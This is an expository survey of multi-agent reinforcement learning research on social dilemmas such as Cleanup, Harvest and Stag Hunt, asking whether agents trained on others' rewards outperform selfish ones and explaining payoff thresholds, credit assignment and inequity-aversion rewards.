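# Do prosocial agents outperform selfish ones? The evidence from multi-agent reinforcement learning

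## Social dilemmas for learning agents and what "outperform" can mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of artificial agents that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Researchers have trained such agents in games where self-interest conflicts with the common good, and have compared agents that learn only from their own rewards with agents that also learn from the rewards of others. Experiments in which the more generous agents collect more reward look like evidence for the view that moral goodness and intelligence support each other. The strength of that evidence depends on what each experiment compared, because "prosocial agents outperformed selfish ones" can describe at least four different findings.

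### How a learning agent works

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation (in the games below, usually a small image of its surroundings), takes an action such as moving or turning, and receives a numerical reward. Its return is its total reward over an episode, which is one full play of the game. The agent's policy, usually stored in a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training typically starts from near-random behavior. It then makes an action more or less likely in similar situations depending on whether the action led to more or less reward than expected.

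Most learning algorithms also discount delayed reward. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. This matters in any game where the benefits of helping arrive late.

With several learners, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which the next state of the world and each agent's reward depend on what every agent does. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such games by how the agents' rewards relate, using football as an example. If players care only about winning, the team shares one objective. If each player also earns a bonus per goal scored, motives are mixed, and a player may shoot when a pass would be better. If someone offers a large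 prize to the first player who scores an own goal, individual incentives directly oppose the team's, which makes the game a social dilemma.

In most of these experiments, each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and behavior that earned reward early in training can stop earning it later. A policy's score therefore depends on the policies of the other agents.

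An agent's training reward is what the learning algorithm pushes it to maximize, while its individual return is what it receives from the game. A selfish agent trains only on its own game reward. A prosocial agent's training reward also depends positively on the rewards of others, or on fairness between agents. Calling an agent prosocial doesn't imply that it has any moral understanding. If every agent trains on the group's total reward, training gives none of them an incentive to exploit the others, and they face a team game. Researchers can still measure each agent's individual return.

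### Three two-player dilemmas

The simplest social dilemmas are matrix games, in which two players simultaneously make a single choice to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the three standard examples with the payoffs below. Each number is one player's payoff, and the games are symmetric.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperate against a defector (S) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) |
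|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

R, S, T and P stand for the reward, sucker, temptation and punishment payoffs. A matrix game counts as a social dilemma if mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect. This can be greed, where exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with them (T > R), or fear, where defecting against a defector pays more than being exploited by one (P > S).

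The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone). The Stag Hunt has only fear. A player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable. Chicken has only greed. Defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, but two defectors get nothing, so in the stable outcomes one player cooperates and the other defects. These differences carry over to the larger games, where they determine whether an agent loses reward by cooperating.

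### Cleanup and Harvest

An agent can cooperate in a matrix game with a single move, but in a richer game it has to learn a whole course of behavior that amounts to cooperating. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than single actions, and that it comes in degrees. They worked with two-player games, Gathering and Wolfpack. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) then introduced the versions of two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest, that much of the later research uses.

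Both are grid worlds seen from above. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and an agent scores 1 point for each apple it eats. An agent can also fire a fining beam at another, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Each fine therefore lowers the group's total score by 51 points, though it may also act as a deterrent.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard at a rate that depends on how clean a distant river is. At each step, a new patch of pollution appears in the river with probability 0.5, until the river is saturated. In the parameters that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues list for their agents, apples regrow with probability 0.03 when the river is clean, and this probability falls linearly to zero when pollution covers 32% of the river. An agent can clean the river with a cleaning beam, but it cannot clean and eat at the same time. Training episodes begin with a saturated river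 and an empty orchard, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans. This is a public goods dilemma, because an agent that cleans gives up time it could spend eating to provide something that benefits every agent.

Harvest is a commons dilemma in which agents are tempted to take too many apples. They cooperate by holding back, rather than by doing work as they do in Cleanup. Apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot refills with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are nearby, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. The average wait is therefore about 20 steps with three or more apples nearby and 200 steps with one. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for the rest of the episode.

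Researchers have since rebuilt both games several times with different maps, numbers of players and growth rules, so scores from one implementation can't be compared directly with scores from another.

### When such a game is a dilemma

To show that a game like Cleanup is a social dilemma, researchers need cooperating and defecting policies to compare. They then count what each earns in groups of different make-up. Suppose the group has N players. In the notation of *OpenSocialJax* (2026), C(x) is the average return of a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) is the average return of a defector in the same company. The game together with those policies is a sequential social dilemma, in the sense that Hughes and colleagues defined in 2018, if three things hold:

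- Full cooperation beats full defection: C(N−1) > D(0).
- Full cooperation beats being the only cooperator: C(N−1) > C(0).
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear: D(x) > C(x) for small x), or when many do (greed: D(x) > C(x) for large x), or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots a player's payoff from cooperating, C(x), and from defecting, D(x), against x, the number of co-players who cooperate. At each x, the higher line shows the player's better choice if the others don't change theirs. When both lines rise to the right, cooperators and defectors alike gain from having more co-players who cooperate.

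For example, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five, in episodes of 2,000 steps. They counted apples eaten and classed a player as a cooperator in an episode if that player spent at least 76 steps cleaning.

| Cooperators among the other four | A cooperator eats | A defector eats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 110 |
| All four | 372 | 466 |

The first two conditions hold, since 372 exceeds both 110 and 150. Greed also holds, because a lone defector among four cleaners eats 94 more apples than it would by joining them. Fear does not hold, because a lone cleaner among four defectors does better than it would by defecting too. The four payoffs are ordered as in Chicken. Defectors ate some apples even when nobody cleaned because these episodes, unlike the agents' training episodes, began with a clean river and a full orchard. The 2018 experiments with trained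 agents had also found greed in Cleanup.

The evidence on Harvest is less consistent. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found fear in the open-field version in *SocialJax*, their suite of fast re-implementations of these games. A single defector severely reduced everyone's returns, but an agent whose companions all cooperated did best by cooperating too, as in a Stag Hunt. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), by contrast, reports that in its version an agent got a higher return by defecting, however many others defected, even though total welfare rose with each added cooperator. Another game in that paper did not meet its criteria for a dilemma, because welfare was highest with one defector in the group.

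Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers obtain their cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues altered the 2018 games, for instance by taking away some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual reward. *OpenSocialJax* gave language models different role descriptions. A Schelling diagram shows payoffs only for the policies used to make it, so a cleverer defector or a more cautious cooperator could move the lines.

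### Why shared reward is hard to learn from

If selfish training leads to an empty orchard, an obvious remedy is to train every agent on the group's total reward. This removes the conflict of interest but introduces a learning problem called credit assignment, in which each agent must work out which actions, by which agents, produced the reward.

Suppose, for example, that an agent in a five-player game has two options, and one earns it 1 point more per episode on average. Its return also varies by chance, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points). If the agent needs the 1-point difference to be twice the standard error of the estimated difference before it can tell which option is better, it must try each option for 32 episodes. If we add the returns of the four other agents to its signal, each just as variable, independent of the rest, and unrelated to its choice, the difference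 stays at 1 point but the variance rises to 20. The agent then needs 160 episodes of each option. Averaging the five returns instead of adding them doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference along with the noise.

Yang and Liu (2026) describe the general pattern in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Following earlier work, they write the variance of an agent's learning signal under shared reward as roughly σ²(self) + (N−1)σ²(others), so the data needed for a given accuracy grow with the number of agents, N. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a more severe example, a simple shared-reward game in which the chance that a learning step goes in the right direction falls exponentially as agents are added, though the paper acknowledges that the game is somewhat artificial.

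In a social dilemma, other agents' rewards carry some useful information. When an agent cleans the river, much of the benefit goes to whoever is in the orchard, and an agent that sees only its own reward misses that benefit. Sharing reward adds this information to the signal, along with a lot of irrelevant variation. Partial sharing should therefore do best in some games, as Guo and colleagues found in Cleanup. The return was 0 with purely individual reward, 1,780 (± 340) when each agent valued a point earned by another at half a point of its own, and 970 (± 90) with fully common reward. They suggest credit assignment as the reason, which fits these results, but they did not isolate its effect. In their open-field Harvest, fully common reward did best.

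Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described a related failure, the lazy agent problem, in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, a two-player football team trains on the number of goals scored, and one player becomes the better shooter first. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Other researchers use the term more loosely for any agent that contributes little under a shared reward because it is rewarded for its teammates' efforts anyway.

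A lazy agent looks just like a free rider from the outside, but the causes differ. A free rider in a selfish group benefits from standing idle, whereas the lazy footballer would raise its own training reward by learning to shoot, but training has failed to teach it to. Hughes and colleagues cited this problem in 2018 as a reason why simply optimizing group reward is ineffective. The SocialJax results suggest that this claim was too strong, at least for Cleanup, where common reward did far better than individual reward but fell well short of the best mixture.

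### Four meanings of "outperform"

Any fair comparison has to use individual returns, because training rewards measure different things for different agents. An agent trained only on what others receive could have a high training reward without collecting any apples itself.

One can compare a whole group of prosocial agents with a whole group of selfish ones. The usual score is the collective return, the sum or per-head average of the individual returns. Hughes and colleagues pair it with a measure of equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient:

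E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ)

where Gᵢ is the return of agent i. It equals 1 when all earn the same, and in a group of five it drops to 0.2 when one agent takes everything. The two scores can disagree. If two agents clean and earn 50 each while three others eat and earn 200 each, the collective return is 700 and equality is about 0.74. Five selfish agents with 20 points apiece have a collective return of only 100 and perfect equality.

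Experiments that train whole groups of agents answer this question, as do those that place groups of language models in similar games. Some of the answer is true by definition, since a game is a social dilemma only if agents do better when they all cooperate than when they all defect. The experiments test whether a prosocial training reward gets agents to cooperate in practice, and whether selfish agents fail to. In some games selfish learners come to cooperate on their own, and the gap between prosocial and selfish groups can then close.

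Another comparison is whether one agent would have earned more if it had been selfish and the other agents had stayed the same. In a Schelling diagram, this difference is the vertical gap between the cooperator and defector curves. In the human Cleanup data, a cooperator earns 94 fewer apples than a defector would alongside four cooperators, but 40 more alongside four defectors. The survey *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes research that takes a planner's viewpoint and seeks higher welfare for the group from research that takes a participant's viewpoint and studies how one agent should deal with varied opponents. Changing a single agent fits the participant's viewpoint. Melting Pot, a test suite that places trained agents among unfamiliar ones, comes closest to this comparison, although it often places several of the tested agents together.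 Theoretical work on caring about a partner covers a harder case, in which the partner notices the change or learns from it and so behaves differently.

Agents in a mixed group can also be compared by their relative shares, and an agent that makes its best available choice can still earn less than the others. In Chicken, a player facing a defector earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperation is the better choice, but the defector earns 4. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues measured how cleaning related to apples collected, both within and between their human groups. Within a group, each extra step of cleaning relative to the group's average was associated with about 0.97 fewer apples relative to the average, while between groups, each extra step in the average amount of cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per person. Relative shares matter most when successful dispositions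 multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear, so experiments on selection and partner choice can give different results from whole-group training runs on the same game.

All of these comparisons measure payoff, which is a poor guide to competence. The selfish agents that scored 0 in the SocialJax version of Cleanup used the same learning algorithm as the agents that scored 1,780. The result doesn't show that they were worse at steering, aiming or planning, because their training reward gave them too little incentive to learn to clean. Guo and colleagues note that agents with strongly altruistic rewards in Harvest may leave apples unpicked for others, which lowers the group's return. That drop doesn't show that the agents are less competent either. To learn whether a prosocial training reward makes an agent more capable, meaning better at achieving goals across tasks, researchers would have to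 train agents under different reward rules and then test them all on tasks that don't affect anyone else's reward. Experiments with team games partly do this when they vary how much reward teammates share and then measure how well the team plays against outsiders.

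## Theory: when caring about a partner raises one's own payoff

If every agent in a group gives weight to the others' rewards, the group may do better simply because everyone cooperates. Less obviously, a single agent can also earn more for itself this way in some games, even when it has no control over its partner's training reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) showed this for games that resemble the Stag Hunt in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. The agent gains because its partner is also learning and may come to cooperate if it keeps meeting cooperation.

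They gave a prosocial agent this training reward:

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts its own and its partner's rewards equally, and one with α = 1 is altruistic. The value of α affects an agent's own return only through the behavior it leads to. Up to 0.5, an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains at least as much. Above 0.5, it may make sacrifices that leave the pair worse off in total. Peysakhovich and Lerer used values of 0 and 0.5 in their experiments.

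### Starting beliefs in a Stag Hunt

In their version of the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 2 each, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. The stag gores a player who hunts alone, for a payoff of, say, −2. As in any Stag Hunt, hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, and only the risk of hunting alone keeps the players from the better one.

To analyze learning, Peysakhovich and Lerer assumed that each player starts with a belief p, the probability that its partner will hunt. The player chooses whichever action has the higher expected training reward. It then raises p if the partner hunted and lowers p if the partner foraged.

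A selfish player expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75. For a player with α = 0.5, the two joint outcomes are still worth 2 and 1, but hunting alone is now worth −0.5, the average of its own −2 and its partner's 1. Foraging while the partner hunts is also worth −0.5, because the player also counts the partner's injury. This player therefore hunts if 2p − 0.5(1 − p) is at least −0.5p + (1 − p), which holds when p is at least 0.375.

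If both players start above their thresholds, both hunt, each sees the other hunt, and their beliefs rise further. If both start below, they settle on foraging in the same way. The set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction. When one player starts above its threshold and the other below, the result depends on how quickly each changes its mind. If the two starting beliefs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thresholds imply these chances:

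| Pair | Both hunt at once | Both forage at once | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One with α = 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one player prosocial halves the chance that the pair goes straight to foraging, though most of that difference moves into the undecided column.

The theorem covers any two-player game with this structure. Let h be the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together and g for hunting alone, with h > c ≥ m > g. The belief needed for hunting is

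p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

Since c is greater than g, p* falls as α rises, so raising either player's α enlarges the basin of joint hunting. When a player's α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), its p* is zero and it hunts whatever it expects its partner to do. The partner then sees only hunting and learns to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer extended the result to symmetric games with more than two strategies in which every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt of this kind.

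In the worked example, the threshold reaches zero only at α = 1. In the Stag Hunt from the earlier table of matrix games, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent always hunts once α is 1/3 or more. This is because a forager gets 3 if its partner hunts and only 1 otherwise, so even a lone hunter helps its partner. But if the partner never learns to hunt, such an agent keeps getting 0 per round when it could get 1 by foraging. In the worked example, an agent with α = 0.5 would eventually switch to foraging against such a partner. The theorem covers only payoffs after learning has settled, not what an agent loses before then.

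### The same arithmetic in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A player with α = 0.5 values mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 1 and either one-sided outcome at 2.5. This player always cooperates, because cooperating is better whether the partner cooperates (3 rather than 2.5) or defects (2.5 rather than 1).

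A selfish partner always defects. The table shows what the game pays an agent, depending on its own disposition and its partner's.

| | Selfish partner | Partner with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 1 | 5 |
| Agent with α = 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Two prosocial agents earn 3 each, while two selfish agents earn 1 each. But an agent earns more by being selfish, whichever kind of partner it has. The choice between being prosocial and being selfish therefore has the same payoffs as the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

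The two games differ in what a selfish partner learns from steady cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, it learns that hunting yields 2 and foraging yields 1, so it joins the hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learns that defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3, so it defects. Caring about a selfish learner therefore raises an agent's own payoff only if it makes cooperating the learner's own best choice. This analysis leaves out reciprocal strategies, which respond to a partner's past behavior and can change the incentives.

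### Learning by trial and error

Because the belief model is simple, Peysakhovich and Lerer tested its prediction on agents trained with policy gradients, the standard method for making rewarded actions more likely. They kept the payoffs of 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs often failed to coordinate on hunting. Making one agent prosocial (α = 0.5) raised the rate of joint hunting almost as much as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee success.

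With five players, the effect of prosociality depended on which agents interacted. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbors. On a star network, where four agents connect only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. On a fully connected network, making one agent prosocial had little effect. This makes sense because an outer agent in the star responds only to the center, while each agent in the full network responds to four others, so a lone prosocial agent accounts for only a quarter of each neighbor's interactions.

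Prosociality had the least effect in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiplier A times the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Any shared level of effort is an equilibrium, and the best is everyone choosing 5. Even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high, groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the other four players choose effort at random, as untrained agents roughly do. Going from 4 to 5 then raises the group's lowest effort only if all four others have chosen 5, a 1 in 1,296 chance. A selfish agent therefore gains from the extra effort, on average, only if A exceeds 1,296. In this experiment, a prosocial agent's training reward mixed its own reward with the group's average. With equal weights, the threshold falls to about 778, because extra effort lowers the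 agent's training reward by only 0.6 times as much as it lowers a selfish agent's. Concern for the others thus lowers the threshold by far too little, and one player's extra effort helps no one if the others make none.

### Grid games and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer then studied games in which agents had to learn a course of behavior. Two agents moved around a 5 × 5 grid, starting with random policies and learning together. The researchers compared the reward of one agent, "our agent", when both were selfish, when both were prosocial, and when only it was prosocial.

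- In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant gives 1 point to the agent that steps on it. Two agents that step on the stag together get 5 each, and an agent that does so alone pays a penalty. The stag moves towards the nearer agent.
- In this paper's Harvest, which shares only its name with the apple-orchard game, plants start young and later mature. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both agents.
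- In Escalation, both agents get 1 point each time they step together onto a marked square. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty proportional to the streak's length.
- Escalation Pong has the same structure but uses an adapted Atari game, which agents play from the screen image. Both score when either hits the ball, and if one misses it, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the rally.

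As in the matrix game, higher risk generally led to less coordination in all four games, and prosocial training rewards led to more. In the two Escalation games, the results changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can coordinate for slightly longer or shorter streaks. Results in the other two games were closer to all or nothing.

One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. The difference comes from what agents encounter while they are still moving at random. In Harvest, an untrained agent often walks onto a mature plant by chance and learns that mature plants are valuable. With α = 0.5, taking a young plant is worth only 0.5, while a mature one is still worth 2, which gives the agent more reason to wait. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

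In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, so that agent is likely to meet it alone and be gored. The agents catch the stag only if both are on its square at the same moment. Early encounters therefore mostly bring a penalty, and even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. If both agents are prosocial, each has a further reason to approach, because leaving its partner to be gored lowers its own training reward. In another version, the stag ran away, and agents never learned to hunt it because random movement rarely brought both of them onto it together.

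So the basin of attraction depends on the payoffs of the two equilibria, the payoffs of the clumsy behavior in between, and how easily agents find the good strategy by chance. Caring about the partner does little to help agents discover how to hunt a stag that flees.

### When caring backfires

Peysakhovich and Lerer gave three limits to their result. If any part of the game is not a Stag Hunt, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If an agent's actions only weakly affect others' rewards, adding those rewards to its training signal mostly adds noise and slows learning, which is the credit assignment problem. And if the partner does not adapt enough to learn cooperation, the agent does better by playing selfishly. Their experiments did little to test this last condition, because both agents always learned from scratch together. A partner that had already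 learned to forage would have been harder to move toward cooperation.

Selfish agents can also reach cooperation from more starting points if they take their partner's learning into account. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) compared ordinary policy-gradient learners with learners that estimate how their present behavior will affect their partner's next updates. Every agent maximized only its own return. In a Stag Hunt, ordinary learners ended up cooperating from 27.0% of starting points and the anticipating learners from 42.6%. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the success rates were 8% for ordinary learners and 32% to 37% for anticipating ones. The results with neural-network policies were noisier. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared prosocial agents with selfish agents that treat their partner as part of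 the environment, so some of the advantage they found may be due to the selfish agents' naive learning rather than their selfishness.

### How much caring is enough

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent can prefer to cooperate even if the weight it gives its partner's payoff, α, is smaller than the weight it gives its own, 1 − α. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5(1 − α) to the agent and cooperating is worth 3, so it prefers to cooperate once α exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1, so it prefers to cooperate once α exceeds 0.2. When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent prefers to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, as a player in Chicken would.

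Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, used thresholds of this kind to measure how hard a game makes cooperation. In their scheme of reward exchange, each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

new reward = s × own reward + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × sum of the others' rewards

A game's self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. A high level means a little concern for others is enough. With two players, keeping a share s produces the same incentives as α = 1 − s, so the level in the example is 0.6. For the games in the earlier table, the level is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in both Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

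In Peysakhovich and Lerer's scheme, the prosocial agent changes only the reward it trains on, and its partner receives nothing extra. Under reward exchange, the players instead agree to transfer reward to each other, so an agent that makes sacrifices gets some of the benefit back.

More players usually make the problem harder. Willis and colleagues described a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector gains 1 point and a cooperator gives the other two players 3 points, split evenly. The level in this game is 3/5. The same calculation gives 3/(n + 2) for n players, or 1/3 for seven, because each player receives a smaller part of the benefit it creates as the group grows. If each player's cooperation instead helps one particular neighbor, and that neighbor can direct its payments to the player who helps it, the three-player level returns to 3/4.

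The measure applies only where every act of cooperation raises the group's total payoff. The Stag Hunt with a payoff of −2 for hunting alone fails this condition, since a lone hunter lowers the pair's total from 2 to −1. An agent that weighs both players' payoffs equally would therefore not hunt if it were sure its partner would forage.

An older measure, the selfishness level, has a weaker requirement. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines it as the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff for some outcome with the highest total to become a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation then only has to be a best reply when the others cooperate. In some games, such as the Tragedy of the Commons, no fraction is large enough, so the selfishness level is infinite.

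*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) derives the selfishness level for two-player dilemmas. If the payoff for being exploited is 0, the level is (T − R)/(2R − T) when T is greater than R, and zero otherwise, where T and R are the temptation and reward payoffs. The 5, 3, 1, 0 game has a selfishness level of 2. At that level, an agent adds twice the group's total to its own payoff, so it counts its own points three times and its partner's twice, which is the same as α = 0.4.

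Players who meet the lower threshold may still fail to coordinate on cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1.5 and S = 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from α = 0.25, but mutual defection remains one until α reaches 0.375. Between those values the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, and whether the players cooperate depends on where they start. Roesch and colleagues showed that this happens at the selfishness level whenever the payoff for mutual defection exceeds T − R. Similarly, the Stag Hunt itself has a selfishness level of zero because cooperation is already an equilibrium, but learners may never reach it.

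Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, derived a similar condition for agents that care about fairness as well as totals. Their agents value an outcome at the logarithm of their own payoff plus α times the logarithm of their partner's. A logarithm rises steeply at low values and flattens out later, so an extra point counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once

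α ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

where S is the payoff for being exploited. If T is no greater than R, no altruism is needed. The numerator measures the temptation to exploit, and the denominator measures the harm to the victim.

The formula requires every payoff to be above zero, and the threshold depends on how much one adds to the payoffs to achieve this. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 2 gives 0.37. Neither change affects the self-interest level. Reaching the threshold makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. With 1 added to each payoff, mutual defection also stays stable until α is about 0.63, so fair-minded agents with α between 0.29 and 0.63 could still get stuck defecting.

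### Measuring the threshold in larger games

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and the same co-authors estimated such thresholds for grid worlds, where they can't be read off a payoff table, by training agents in three Melting Pot games. To start from a bad outcome deliberately, they trained one selfish agent alone and then added others one at a time until the game was full. In Commons Harvest, a seven-player relative of Harvest, all the training runs did well with up to four agents, but with five or more the agents stripped the patches bare. The researchers then continued training while lowering each agent's share of its own reward in steps. If even these agents began to cooperate at some share, that was good evidence that no selfish equilibrium remained.

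The table gives the average collective return over five runs for the shares around the threshold.

| Share of own reward kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimate for each game is based on the largest share whose result was not statistically worse than the best. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The jump in Commons Harvest is sharp, but the Clean Up estimate depends on the significance cutoff. The result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counts as worse under the paper's cutoff of 0.1 but not under the more common 0.05.

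An agent that keeps 29% of its reward splits the other 71% among six co-players, so it values a point earned by any one of them at only about 0.4 of its own. In Clean Up, where the agent keeps 25%, the figure is 0.5, the same ratio that gave the best result in Guo and colleagues' version of the game.

The agents' starting point mattered here too. Groups of agents that had previously only played alone also learned to cooperate while keeping a slightly larger share than the estimated level, though they learned more slowly, and purely selfish groups still failed. Agents that had not yet learned to exploit one another therefore needed less concern for others than agents that had.

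In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the eater, while a green one gives 2 points shared among all five players. Green mushrooms are still the better choice for a selfish agent, because eating one makes more of them grow and the other players then eat those too. The game is therefore not a dilemma, though the immediate rewards make it look like one. Sharing reward did not help, and returns fell slightly. Agents trained in the full group from the start did not learn the delayed benefit of green mushrooms and ate mostly red ones. This failure to learn, which an observer could easily mistake for selfishness, caused their low returns.

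A self-interest level describes what a whole group needs, and some members may not gain until rewards are transferred. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time and collected no apples. If a group collects 4,613 apples and each agent keeps 25% of its own and shares the rest, the cleaner would receive the equivalent of about 577, not far below the group's average of 659. If the agents had only trained on each other's rewards, without transferring any, the cleaner's individual return would have been zero.

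Xu and colleagues used their fair objective to address this kind of inequality. They trained seven agents in Cleanup for short, 100-step episodes. When all agents maximized the plain sum of returns, the group collected about 40 apples per episode, and only two agents learned to harvest. When all maximized the sum of the logarithms of returns, the group collected about 120, spread fairly evenly. Their explanation is that the fair objective scales down the signal from agents that already earn a lot, so the effects of each agent's own actions are easier to detect. If so, part of the gain comes from easier learning rather than from fairness itself.

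Xu and colleagues also varied α, the weight on others. With their main algorithm, groups collected the most apples at α = 0.7 and the fewest at α = 1, where agents were fully altruistic. Groups at 0.2 collected fewer than those at 0.7 because the agents had too little reason to clean. A second, less stable algorithm did best at 0.5. The researchers have no proof that either algorithm converges to an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that apples in their version regrew too fast for seven agents to make them very scarce.

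## Training runs that compare whole groups of prosocial and selfish agents

Researchers can make agents prosocial by having them share reward, but also by penalizing inequality. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with penalties for earning more or less than the others, and compared them with selfish groups. Each kind of penalty worked well in only one game, and the one that worked in Harvest did so because it led agents to fine each other.

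### Guilt and envy as penalties

The rule comes from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, earning more. In a single-move game, an agent can simply compare payoffs. In Cleanup, two equally successful agents seldom eat on the same step, so a step-by-step comparison would make each look rich at one moment and poor at the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total in which old rewards fade:

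e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the agent's game reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. In a group of N, agent i then trains on

uᵢ = rᵢ − (a/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (b/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The first sum counts only agents that have recently earned more than agent i, so a weights its envy. The second counts only those that have earned less, so b weights its guilt. The researchers tried many values and got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. Later researchers evolved such weights.

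Suppose three of the five agents each eat an apple every five steps while the other two clean, and the running totals fade by 5% per step. An eater's total then averages 4, and a cleaner's is 0. With b = 0.05, an eater loses (0.05/4) × (4 + 4) = 0.1 points per step to guilt, half of the 0.2 it earns from apples. A lone eater among four cleaners would lose all 0.2. An eater with three other eaters and one cleaner would lose only 0.05, and if nobody eats, the penalty is zero. The guilt penalty therefore gives an eater the strongest incentive to cooperate when most of the group already cooperates.

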